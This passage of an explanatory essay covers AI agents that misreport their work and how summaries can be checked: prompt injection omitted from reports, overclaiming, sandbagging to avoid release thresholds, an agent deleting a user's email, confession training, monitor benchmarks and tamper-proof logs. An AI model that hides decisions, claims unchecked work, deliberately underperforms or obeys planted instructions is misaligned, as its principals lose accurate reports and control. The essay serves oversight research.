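Anthropic thinks both omissions most likely came from training against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI will read. The training teaches the model to ignore suspicious or malformed results, and the model seems to have left them out of its report as well. Anthropic did not find the two cases particularly concerning in themselves and saw no sign that the training had led this model to conceal things more widely.

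Its researchers then looked at the model's internal activity during the first case. They used a tool that separates this activity into about three million patterns, called features, which they label by looking at the texts that activate them. A feature for prompt injection was active when the model read the search results, and one for ignoring prompt injections was active before it replied, which supports Anthropic's explanation. But features labelled "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations" were active too. The researchers concluded that the model had correctly recognised the results as planted and had also represented its silence as concealment. They saw similar combinations in several other training transcripts, including one in which the model silently ignored an instruction to write in capitals.

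They also had the model continue the transcripts from other points of view, such as those of the user or someone analysing the conversation. It mostly judged the replies to be an appropriate way to resist an attack. Still, 12 of 30 analyses of the first case raised the possibility that the reply was uncooperative or deceptive. None of the analyses of the second case did, but the simulated user was noticeably concerned in 5 of 10 continuations.

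The feature labels are weaker evidence of intent than they sound. Anthropic found that a feature for fraud and deception was also active when the model played a character in a harmless call-centre exercise. A feature can be active because a situation resembles deception, even if the model didn't set out to deceive anyone. Both cases also involved unfinished versions of the model in unusual, invented situations.

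The same confusion between ignoring an instruction and leaving it out of a report could easily affect a digest. Suppose a supplier's email to the shop contains a hidden line telling any AI reader to accept a 12% price rise. The AI should not obey the line, but if it leaves the email out of the digest, the owner won't learn that a supplier tried to manipulate her AI, and she might want to find another supplier if she knew. This can happen even if no evaluator has rewarded good news.

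### Would an AI that wants to help avoid the problem?

One simple argument is that it wouldn't. The owner wants to hear about anything that could change what she allows, so an AI that tries to do what she wants will try to tell her. A reassuring summary would therefore be a sign that the AI is trying to do something else, such as look successful. Greenblatt takes roughly this view when he counts overselling as evidence that current AIs are not genuinely trying to do what they should.

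The argument is convincing for false claims, because we can't reasonably interpret the owner's wishes as including being told that the AI checked refunds when it didn't. The argument also covers gaps the AI knows about, and the AI often seems to know about them. When Greenblatt asked an AI whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

Some evidence suggests that developers can train models to be more honest in this way. OpenAI taught o3 to read and reason about a set of principles against covert behaviour before acting. In tests, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautions that the model may have become better at recognising tests, which would make the improvement look larger than it is.

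For omissions the argument is much weaker, because an AI can want to help without knowing what the owner needs to be told. Suppose a supplier raises its prices by 4.8%. The AI accepts, since the rise is under the 5% limit and changing suppliers would cost more. It considers the decision routine and correct, so it leaves it out of the digest. But the owner had been thinking of dropping that supplier and would have refused. If the AI had known that, it would have asked her first. Its mistake about her wishes led it both to accept the increase and to leave it out of the digest. A well-meaning AI is therefore likely to omit some of the decisions that its principal would have reversed.

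More feedback from her might not correct this. Lang and colleagues tried giving the learning process an exact model of what the evaluator could see and what she would infer from it. In three of four test cases, this produced the best behaviour where standard RLHF had failed, although they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the AI still hid its errors. A successful installation produced the same log whether or not the AI had switched off error messages, so the evaluator's choices couldn't show whether she minded. Similarly, if a refund looks the same in the shop owner's digest whether or not the AI checked the order history, her approval can't teach it that she cares about the checks.

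Her stated wishes can also conflict with what she would want on reflection. Suppose she has told the AI to keep the digest short and mention only problems. Neither the 212 refunds in March nor the unused power to renew contracts is a problem, so an obedient AI would leave both out. Another AI, equally eager to help, might decide that she would want to know about both and send her a page she didn't ask for. Anthropic has no single rule for a similar question. It says that a model's silence about an attempted prompt injection may be desirable in many cases but not in others.

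A person's instructions about what to report cover only what she thinks to mention. If she has forgotten that the AI is allowed to renew contracts, she won't ask about renewals, and an AI trying to respect her wishes may take her silence to mean she doesn't need a reminder.

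## How can a missing item be found, and fidelity be measured?

Whatever causes an omission, the shop owner can't find it by reading the digest more carefully. She has to start from the record.

A checker can find false statements and overclaims by checking whether the record supports each statement in the summary, which serves as the list of things to check. To find omissions, she has to go through the record and check whether the summary mentions each item that belongs in it. She has to judge which items those are, because a month's log contains many that a summary should leave out.

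Hospitals that use AI to summarise patients' charts already face this problem. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 such summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 statements that the chart didn't support. It also cites a study of emergency department summaries by GPT-4, in which 47% had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements. Yet most research on checking these summaries focuses on unsupported statements.

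### Scoring the shop's digest

The shop's digest has one statement for each of the 12 grants it mentions, and the one about deleting email lacks its condition. Here is how it scores:

| Measure | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 11 of 12 | 0.92 |
| Coverage of all grants | 12 of 20 | 0.60 |
| Coverage of consequential grants | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |
| The same, if a grant without its limit counts as missing | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |

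The digest scores 0.92 if the email statement is counted as wrong, and a checker who ignored conditions would give it 12 out of 12. Either way, someone who saw only the score would think the digest was excellent, although it omits three of the five consequential grants.

A single score can combine routine and consequential grants by giving them different weights:

weighted coverage = total weight of the grants mentioned ÷ total weight of all grants

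If each consequential grant has a weight of 5 and each routine grant a weight of 1, the record's five consequential and 15 routine grants have a total weight of 40. The digest mentions two consequential grants and ten routine ones, with a total weight of 20, so it scores 0.50. Counting the email grant as missing lowers the score to 15 out of 40, or about 0.38.

The score depends on the chosen weights. With equal weights the digest scores 0.60, and its score falls toward 0.40 as the weight on consequential grants grows. A vendor who chose the weights after seeing the digest could pick ones that raise its score. The combined score can also hide which grants are missing. A digest that listed all 15 routine grants but only one consequential grant would also score 20 out of 40, so the coverage of consequential grants is worth reporting separately.

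Longer digests also tend to score higher on coverage. A digest that copied the whole record would score 1.00 on every measure here, so digests can be compared fairly only if they have the same length limit. None of these scores depends on order or emphasis.

### Following a claim back to its evidence

Checking a statement about a grant usually means comparing it with one entry in the record. Statements about work, such as "I checked every refund against the order history", are harder to check because the evidence may be spread over hundreds of log entries.

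*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that collects this evidence for the reader. It runs alongside a coding agent and copies the agent's messages, commands and results as they occur, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own account. A language model then groups these records into steps and draws labelled links between them. A link may show, for example, that a step produced a file, that a test checked a change, or that a result supports a claim. A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report and follow the links back to the original log entries.

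In one of the paper's two examples, an agent added a function to a software library and its tests passed. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing data, added a safeguard and another test, and ran the tests again. Its final status reported one passing run. A reader could use the links to see which test had checked which behaviour, and so how much the claim of success covered. With a similar tool, the shop owner could click on the claim about refunds and see whether the AI looked up all 212 orders or only 40.

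Kim and colleagues did not measure how often the links are right, or whether reviewers catch more errors with them. The copied log entries are reliable, but the groups and links are a model's interpretation. The researchers say this interpretation can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original entries visible.

In principle, the links could also reveal omissions, since an action that no claim refers to has no link to the report. But nearly every action would be unlinked. The typical coding session studied by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had 59 actions and four claims, so a list of unlinked actions would have at least 55 entries, and the reviewer would still have to decide which of them mattered.

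### An AI judge that was too lenient

Checking claims by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a language model whether the log supports each one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this for the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. To test the model, they then had a person judge 99 of those claims against the log without seeing the model's answers.

| | AI judge accepted | AI judge rejected |
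|---|---|---|
| Human coder accepted | 29 | 7 |
| Human coder rejected | 37 | 26 |

The AI judge accepted 66 of the 99 claims (67%), while the human coder accepted 36 (36%). They agreed on 55 claims, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.185.

The AI judge's errors were mostly acceptances of claims that the human coder had rejected. Of the 63 claims the coder rejected, the judge accepted 37, or 59%. A checker like this would approve more unsupported claims than it caught, so a principal who relied on it would get false reassurance from the checker as well as from the summary.

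The 59% doesn't apply to claims in general, because these were the harder claims and the researchers selected them to include each kind of verdict. Easier errors, such as a false refund cap, need no AI judge because software can compare the two numbers. The result also depends on one human coder's decisions. Despite these limits, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the judge's estimate of how many claims were false, and they reported the failed test in full.

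AI judges do better on some questions than on others. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, a model judging whether a summary still contained an instruction agreed with a human on all 50 examples checked. That question only requires comparing two short pieces of text. Deciding whether a log supports the claim "all tests pass" is harder, because the judge has to recognize what counts as running the tests and could easily mistake a search through the test files for a test run.

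Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and marking the claim if there is no such action. The shop's digest could then show "all refunds were valid" with a note that the log contains no check of this. The note would be more useful to the owner than an overall accuracy score, because she would know which sentence to doubt.

### Estimating what belonged in the summary

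An omission detector has to answer two questions: whether an item is important enough to include, and whether the summary includes it. Lin and colleagues answer them separately. Their system, OmitEHR, checks summaries of hospital stays, and it learns what is important from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past:

1. A language model compares the notes from each of 5,000 past hospital stays with the clinician's summary. It labels every sentence in the notes as stated in the summary, indirectly reflected in it, or absent.
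2. A smaller model learns from these labels to predict how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence from a new patient's notes.
3. The system keeps the 100 highest-ranked sentences for that patient.
4. A language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of the 100. Those it doesn't cover are candidate omissions.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 AI-written summaries. They also reviewed ten per summary from a similar system that used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the importance of every sentence. The clinicians did not know which system had produced each candidate.

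| Clinicians who confirmed the omission | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini rating importance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 141 of 250 (56%) | 83 of 250 (33%) |
| Both | 71 of 250 (28%) | 17 of 250 (7%) |

In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one missing item that both clinicians agreed the summary should have contained.

Importance was harder to judge than coverage. At least one clinician rejected 179 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates, 146 of them because the information wasn't important enough and 66 because the summary already covered it (some drew both objections). The two clinicians also disagreed with each other about 70 of the 250, and no detector can satisfy both when they want different things in the summary.

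It is less certain that learning from past summaries ranks sentences better than asking a model. OmitEHR scored slightly higher on the large test set, but GPT-5-mini had supplied the labels for that test. On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, GPT-5-mini scored higher, though the difference could be due to chance. OmitEHR seemed better at picking out sentences that the clinician's summary stated directly.

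The review shows how many candidates were real omissions, but not how many omissions OmitEHR missed. To find that out, clinicians would have to read about 580 sentences for each patient. OmitEHR probably missed many, because it checked only its 100 highest-ranked sentences against the summary, and these contained only about 52% of the sentences labelled important. The clinicians may also have accepted some candidates too readily, because an AI-written note explained the background to each one and the researchers included no false candidates to test the clinicians' judgment.

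The process is cheap enough to run on every digest. It took under 20 seconds per summary and cost $0.03 to $0.13, depending on the model that checked coverage. The language model checks at most 100 sentences however long the record is, so checking a busy month would cost about the same as checking a quiet one.

A shop owner has no archive of digests she wrote herself, so her AI would have nothing similar to learn from. A company with thousands of customers could look at which grants they often change after reading about them, but it would learn only what a typical customer cares about. It would also learn from their oversights. If most customers have never thought about who receives their own customers' addresses, they won't have changed that grant, and the system might conclude that address sharing is unimportant.

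### Changing a fact to see whether the summary depends on it

It can also be hard to tell whether a summary covers a fact, because the summary may word it differently. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests this by changing the source instead of searching the summary.

Suppose the shop's record says "refunds up to $200" and the digest repeats that figure. If someone changes the record to $500, the digest becomes a less likely summary of it. If the digest says only "handles refunds", the change should make little difference. A language model can measure this, because it can assign a probability to each word of a given summary after reading a given source:

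dependence = average log-probability of the summary's words with the original source − the same average with the altered source

A large value suggests that the summary includes the fact, and a value near zero suggests that it doesn't.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained a chosen fact, and the other was the same except that the fact was missing or vague, such as "a large share" for "nearly three quarters". The method's score was the chance that it would rank a random summary without its fact as more likely to have an omission than a random summary with its fact. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

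With one altered version of the source, the four language models tested scored between 0.713 and 0.779. Averaging over up to three altered versions raised the range to 0.764 to 0.825. The best of the methods that compared only the summary's text with the fact scored 0.640, although several of those were the researchers' own approximations of published methods. When the researchers altered the source using a change meant for a different example, the score fell almost to chance, so the method was responding to the particular fact.

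But the method was also sensitive to wording. Replacing a phrase in the source with a synonymous one changed the summary's probability too. When the researchers subtracted this effect, the scores with one altered version fell from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624. (Four of the 80 pairs had no usable paraphrase, so the comparison isn't exact.) The method may therefore do worst on digests that paraphrase a grant, which is where it would be most useful.

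It scored higher on quantities (0.888) than on qualifications (0.766) or the reasons for a decision (0.719), though each group had only 20 to 24 pairs. On that evidence, it would be more likely to detect a missing spending cap than a missing qualification such as "only after the owner confirms". It could also fail on simple amounts, and in one example it failed to distinguish a summary with "two years" from one with "several years".

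The method also requires someone to choose the facts to test. That is easy for the shop, which can list all 20 grants, but a simpler check would then find the eight missing ones immediately. The digest's writer could tag each sentence with the number of the grant it describes, and software could list the grants that have no sentence. Someone would still have to check whether each tagged sentence includes the grant's conditions.

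### Planting items when the answer must be known

To find out how many omissions a checker misses, researchers need a case where they already know everything there is to find. They can create one by planting items, as OverclaimBench did with serious defects.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) planted items in two of AgentMonBench's three tests. The benchmark measures how well a language model can monitor a coding agent's work and find consequential decisions that the user should verify.

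SpecGAP, the first test, has 100 software projects, each with a document describing what the program should do. The researchers deleted four or five important requirements from each document, 484 in all, and left the code unchanged. In one example, the deleted requirement is the rule for scoring unanswered questions, which could reverse the ranking of the models being compared. The monitor has to find behaviour that is in the code but not in the document. This is close to finding omissions in a digest, with the code as the record and the document as the digest.

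SilentSwap leaves the document complete and changes the code. The researchers made five changes to each of 100 projects so that the program no longer did what its document described. They accepted a change only if the project's existing tests still passed and a new test, written for that change, passed before the change and failed after it. They also checked that the five changes didn't interfere with one another. The monitor has to find where the code doesn't match the document, which resembles checking a digest for false statements.

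These precautions would also be useful in a test of digests. A researcher could add ten consequential grants to a copy of the shop's record and count how many the digest mentions. The researcher would have to use a copy, because adding a grant to the live record would give the AI a power that the owner never approved. The planted grants should also look like her real ones, since a writer could easily notice one that stood out. Ten grants would give only a rough estimate, though. If the digest mentioned six, its true coverage of such grants could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to just over 80%.

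### Decisions that users objected to

Tests with planted items measure what a monitor can find, but the researchers decide which items are important. FeedbackTrace, the third test in AgentMonBench, relies on real users' judgment instead. Sun and colleagues chose 100 coding sessions in which a developer had objected to something the agent did, such as taking an approach the developer didn't want. They gave the monitor each session up to, but not including, the objection. The monitor had to name the one decision that the user most needed to confirm and cite the evidence for it.

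The researchers tested eight models on all three tests, with and without a program that organises the evidence. The program doesn't use a language model. For a session, it groups the user's requests, the agent's actions and the agent's replies, and keeps related tasks together. For code, it groups each condition with the operation it controls and the result. The monitor then reads these groups instead of the raw material.

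The scores run from 0 to 1. In each cell, the first is without the help and the second is with it:

| Model | Deleted requirements (SpecGAP) | Location of changed code (SilentSwap) | Decisions users objected to (FeedbackTrace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.460 → 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
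| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.258 → 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

The SpecGAP score falls both when a monitor misses a deleted requirement and when it reports something that isn't one. Organising the evidence helped most with locating changed code, where all eight models improved. It helped less with FeedbackTrace, where seven of the eight models ended up between 0.48 and 0.52.

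An answer scored 1 if it matched the reference decision, 0.5 if it identified the decision incompletely, and 0 otherwise. A monitor could therefore score near 0.5 overall by being right in half the sessions or by identifying the decision incompletely in every one.

FeedbackTrace examined the failures of three models that had used the organised evidence. By one AI grader's count, each model failed in 55 to 59 of the 100 sessions, and in every failure, the relevant events were in the material the model had read. Like OmitEHR's rejected candidates, these failures suggest that judging importance is harder than finding the evidence. A better search tool won't help a monitor that has already read about a contract renewal but fails to identify it as something the owner would object to.

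More recent or more expensive set-ups might score higher, because all eight models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to low. The two AI models that graded the FeedbackTrace answers differed by almost 0.1 on average, so the small gaps between the monitors mean little. The test includes only decisions that a developer noticed and complained about. A monitor that did well on it might still miss decisions that users never find out about, which are the ones a digest most needs to mention.

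### False alarms

In the main FeedbackTrace test, the instructions told the monitor that every session contained a decision worth raising. A monitor for real digests wouldn't know this. Sun and colleagues therefore gave three models 50 sessions that contained such a decision and 50 that didn't, and asked whether the user needed to hear about anything. With the evidence organised, the results were:

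| Model | Flagged when it should have | Flagged when it shouldn't have |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught the most decisions, but it flagged almost every session. GLM-5.3 was much better at telling sessions with a decision the user should hear about from sessions without one. Most of its warnings could still be false in ordinary use, where few sessions need attention. Suppose 10 sessions out of 100 contain such a decision. At these rates, GLM-5.3 would flag five or six of those 10 and about 14 of the other 90. The user would get around 20 warnings, and roughly one in four would be justified.

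An owner might accept 20 doubtful items from a monitor that reports once a month, since looking at them takes a few minutes. She would probably start ignoring a monitor that interrupted her 20 times a week. This is a reason to put doubtful items in the digest instead of sending each one as an alert, though it makes the digest longer.

Long records make the task harder. Without help, three models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions, but in 42% of the longest third. Organising the evidence raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 percentage points. A month of the shop's log could easily be longer than these sessions.

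The researchers also added their evidence tools and a set of review instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran each of five research tasks once with them and once without. In one task, Codex without the additions reported that a check of an outside service had passed. All four parts of the check had passed, but they had used a stored response and never contacted the service. A reviewer who followed the claim to the log would have found four passes and might well have stopped there. With the tools and instructions, Codex reported that the live connection remained unverified.

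In all five tasks, the additions led Codex to disclose an important issue that it had otherwise missed or settled without asking. But they may not account for all of the improvement. Codex ran each task only once under each condition, and the instructions told it what kinds of problem to look for, so a checklist alone might have produced some of it.

### What a spot check can find

The owner can also check a few items herself. To find omissions, she must pick items from the record and look for each one in the digest. If she picks from the digest's 12 statements instead, she won't find the three consequential grants it leaves out, even if she checks all 12.

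Suppose she picks five of her 20 grants at random. The chance that none of them is one of the three missing consequential grants is:

(17/20) × (16/19) × (15/18) × (14/17) × (13/16) = 0.40

So she has a 0.60 chance of finding at least one. If she draws only two, but from the five consequential grants, she misses all three only when she happens to pick the two that the digest mentions:

(2/5) × (1/4) = 0.10

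Her chance of finding at least one is now 0.90. She would have to draw about ten grants from the full list to do as well. If she also compares the conditions, she will find at least one problem in any two grants she picks, because four of the five consequential grants have something wrong with them.

This digest is unusually bad, so it is easy to catch. If only one consequential grant were missing, drawing two of the five would find it with probability 0.40, and drawing five of all 20 would find it with probability 0.25. Repeating the check each month would help if the digest kept leaving out the same grant, which seems likely because models are consistent in what they include. Drawing two of the five each month would then find it within three months with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78.

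The targeted check depends on knowing which five grants are consequential. If the owner leaves that choice to the AI that wrote the digest, a grant that the AI wrongly considers routine will be missing from both the digest and the list she draws from. She could mark the consequential grants herself when she gives them, or ask a separate checker to do it. An occasional draw from the full list would still be worthwhile, because she may have misjudged some too.

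Decisions are harder to sample than grants, because there are more of them and the bad ones may be rare. If the AI wrongly paid ten of March's 212 refunds, a random sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If it wrongly paid only one, the chance would be about 9%. To find rare mistakes, she would do better to have software pick out refunds that look unusual, such as those just under the $200 limit or several to the same customer, and add a few random ones to look for problems she hasn't thought of.

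## Who should write the summary, and who should check it?

Spot checks like these need a record that the acting AI can't alter and a list of important grants that the digest's writer didn't choose. An owner who buys an AI agent as a finished product may have neither, because its supplier may keep the log and decide which model writes the digest. If the choice were hers, she would have four kinds of writer to pick from:

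| Writer | What it knows | Reason to hide something | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The acting AI | Its own reasons, and whatever it still has in memory | Training may have favoured reports that look successful | Almost nothing | Claims work it didn't do, or leaves gaps unmentioned |
| The acting AI, with a second report scored only for honesty | The same | Weaker, because admitting a fault costs it nothing | Extra training for the developer, and one more report to read | Leaves out faults it hasn't noticed |
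| A different model working from the record | Whatever the software logged | None on its own account | Another model's time, and access to the record | Reads part of the record, or misjudges what matters |
| Fixed software that lists grants and limits | Each grant exactly as stored | None | Programming it once | Explains nothing, and copies any mistake in the record |

Fixed software is the most reliable way to report what the AI is authorized to do. It will print "accept supplier price rises up to 5%" every month without dropping the figure. But its output won't show that the 5% limit applies to each rise. A supplier that raised its prices by 5% four times in a year would end up charging 21.6% more (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.216), and the AI could then renew the contract for another 12 months at the new price. A reader would have to connect the permission to accept price rises with the permission to renew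 contracts to see this, and a language model might make that connection for her.

The AI that made the decisions is the only writer with direct access to its reasons. The record may show that it accepted a 4.8% rise on March 9, but not that it considered another supplier and found the delivery times too long. A digest is more useful with that information. But by the end of the month, the AI's context may have been compacted several times, and it could easily give a plausible reason instead of the real one.

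A different model has no work of its own to defend, and it can include facts that the acting AI left out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* simulated supervisors who read a coding agent's report and then gave it instructions. Revealing a fact that the report had omitted changed those instructions 18.9 percentage points more often than repeating a fact the supervisors already had (95% confidence interval 10.2 to 28.0). This suggests that agents leave out facts that would change what a principal asks for, though a shop owner may react differently from a simulated supervisor. The new instructions seldom mentioned the added fact explicitly, and the study doesn't show that the agent's work improved, partly because many of the tasks were already solved by then.

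The outside model's main weakness is that it may not read everything, as happened in OverclaimBench's planning task. Software can log which entries the writer of a digest opened and print the count at the bottom of the page.

### A second report, scored only for honesty

The acting AI might give a better account of itself if admitting a fault cost it nothing. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way of training for this:

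1. The model answers the user. OpenAI scores the answer as usual for correctness, helpfulness, safety, style and so on.
2. A system message then asks for a "confession". The model lists every explicit or implied instruction the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgement calls.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession for whether the list is complete, the judgements are accurate and the doubts are all there.
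4. That score affects only the confession. Admitting to cheating can't lower the score for the answer, so the model keeps whatever it gained by cheating.

In the invented file-review example, bluffing could score higher than admitting a gap because the evaluator marked down the admission. The judge of a confession would give the honest admission full marks, so a false claim couldn't score higher on average, no matter how rarely the judge caught one.

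The judge can still make mistakes, and OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honest confessions should still earn more reward than lies because honesty is easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but a model that did trick the tests can show exactly how, and the judge will usually be able to verify that. Honesty earns more than lying as long as the judge verifies honest confessions more than half the time.

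OpenAI tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting. In one task, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences even though the counts were wrong, and such tricks fooled the judge more and more often during training. The same judge scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model reported nearly all its failures.

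OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be 8.8% if the model broke them in half the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. A shop owner would care more about this share, because it is the chance that her AI won't confess when it has broken an instruction.

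Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training, using a newer and somewhat improved training run. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, since even before training it rarely confessed to something it hadn't done. When it had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to admit that it had failed an instruction instead of saying it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that scoring above 50% would prevent its release. Some models deliberately answer badly in that situation. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the threshold. The equivalent in a digest would be "I did not check 172 refunds against the order history" with no mention that the AI had stopped checking because the order system was slow.

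According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. That is reassuring about the model's motives, but much less reassuring about digests, because a confession only covers how well the model followed its instructions. When the shop's AI accepts a 4.8% price rise from a supplier the owner was about to drop, it hasn't broken any instruction, so it has nothing to confess. A confession also wouldn't mention an unused grant, since it doesn't cover what else the AI was free to do. If compaction has removed a limit, the AI can't list that limit among its instructions.

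Barak and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that a model might answer people's questions honestly but leave out things nobody thought to ask about, and that reading the model's private reasoning may be better for finding such surprises. In their comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, although many of the tests measured subtle influences on the model and weren't well suited to confessions.

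### Other ways of getting a model to own up

Training a model to admit factual mistakes can also make it more willing to disclose other things. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. They then gave it a hidden objective to pursue alongside a user's task. When they questioned it afterwards, it tended to disclose the objective, despite instructions to keep it secret. The researchers still had to ask, so a digest that relied on this would need a set of questions to put to the model each time.

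Asking for a second report without training the model to be honest in it may achieve much less. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) describes one case in which the prompt told the model to fill in a structured self-report alongside its answer, and the self-report repeated the answer's account. This is a single case study, and OpenAI's confessions differ because OpenAI trained for honesty and requested the confession after the answer was finished. But a supplier could add an "honesty section" to its digests in an afternoon, and the owner would have no way of knowing whether it was backed by honesty training or only by a prompt.

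Self-reports can also describe faults the model doesn't have. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested whether models confess to traits nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did so on 17.5% to 20% of the 40 questions about each of four traits. Two Qwen models did so on 2.5% or fewer. If an AI made false confessions as often as Llama did, its owner would soon stop reading any of its confessions.

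Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, add a small component to a model so that it describes, in plain language, any hidden behaviour it has picked up in training. The component detected all seven behaviours that the researchers had implanted, while the closest earlier method missed some and reported wrong ones instead. The method needs the training data, so it is a tool for whoever trained the model, and it describes tendencies rather than specific actions. A supplier could use it to discover that its refund agent had learned to favour customers who threaten bad reviews. A digest written from a single shop's record would be unlikely to reveal this.

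### Keeping the record where the agent can't change it

Anyone other than the acting AI who writes the summary depends on the record of what the AI did, and so does anyone who checks the summary. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes that two kinds of company keep logs of what agents do. The deployer runs the agent for its users and can therefore see all its inputs and outputs. The provider of any tool or service the agent uses sees only the requests it receives. The paper compares this logging with the ways shareholders monitor managers, such as audits and company reports.

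Two separate logs are better than one because differences between them can reveal omissions. If the supplier's log lists 212 refunds in March and the payment company's lists 215, three are missing from the supplier's log. The owner can find this out by comparing the totals, without relying on an AI to report it.

Chan and colleagues leave open whether a log should record every action or only those above some level of significance. The second option saves storage and protects privacy, but somebody has to decide in advance what is significant. A log that omitted refunds under $100 would omit a hundred refunds of $95, and so would a perfect summary of that log. Chan and colleagues also note that people who run an agent on their own computers may have no deployer. Summer Yue was running OpenClaw on her own computer when it deleted her email.

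According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious add-on or tool can overwrite. The paper recommends that only the software running the agent be able to write to the log, and only by adding entries. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a centre at NIST, the US standards institute, has called for logs that agents can't tamper with.

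The usual technique is a hash chain. Software computes a short fingerprint of each log entry and includes it in the next entry. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored after it. Someone who controlled the whole log could still recompute every later fingerprint, so the newest one has to be stored somewhere they don't control. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes putting such fingerprints on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. For a shop, automatically emailing the newest fingerprint to the owner's accountant might work as well.

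A hash chain can prove that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them, but not that the software logged everything or that an approval listed under the owner's name really came from her. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reviews guidance that software should create each entry when the event happens, not reconstruct it afterwards, and that the entry should name the agent, the person who authorised it, the data and the operation. The researchers consider it a separate question whether a log stays complete and fast when an agent is busy. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but an agent that handles refunds and courier contracts probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

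None of this guarantees that the principal can read the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to provide screens where ordinary users can inspect what an agent did for them, and to log the plans that the agent rejected. Logging rejected plans would help with a digest, because the log might show that the shop's AI had considered asking the owner about the 4.8% rise and decided not to.

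### Can one model check another?

The cheapest option is to have the model that wrote the digest check it, but models tend to favour their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had language models rank answers to medical questions, including their own, and compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the ranks outside judges gave the same answer. Every judge in the main test ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did, even after the researchers adjusted for the order of the answers and for judges that score everything generously.

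The comparison with outsiders matters because a model might prefer its own answer for a good reason. A model that scores its own answer 8 out of 10 and a rival's 6 may be unbiased if its answer really is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures bias as the difference between the model's score for its own answer and a trusted reference score for that answer. In this example, the bias is 0 if the reference score is 8, and 1 if it is 7.

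*UDA* (2025) found that some models overrate their own answers and others underrate them. On one collection of questions, the bias ranged from −38% to +90% relative to other judges. An owner can't assume a typical bias and correct for it, so someone would have to measure the bias of the model she uses.

Hiding who wrote the text doesn't solve the problem. When the medical study's researchers revealed the names, the bias shrank by about 8%, though they had expected it to grow. They think the judges prefer text like their own and don't need to recognise it as theirs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's can itself bias the judgement in either direction.

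These experiments are about which answer is better, whereas a digest's checker could be given a narrower question with a definite answer, such as whether the digest mentions the 12-month limit on renewals. It would be unwise to rely on this to remove bias, because *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites earlier work in which bias persisted even under fully objective scoring rules.

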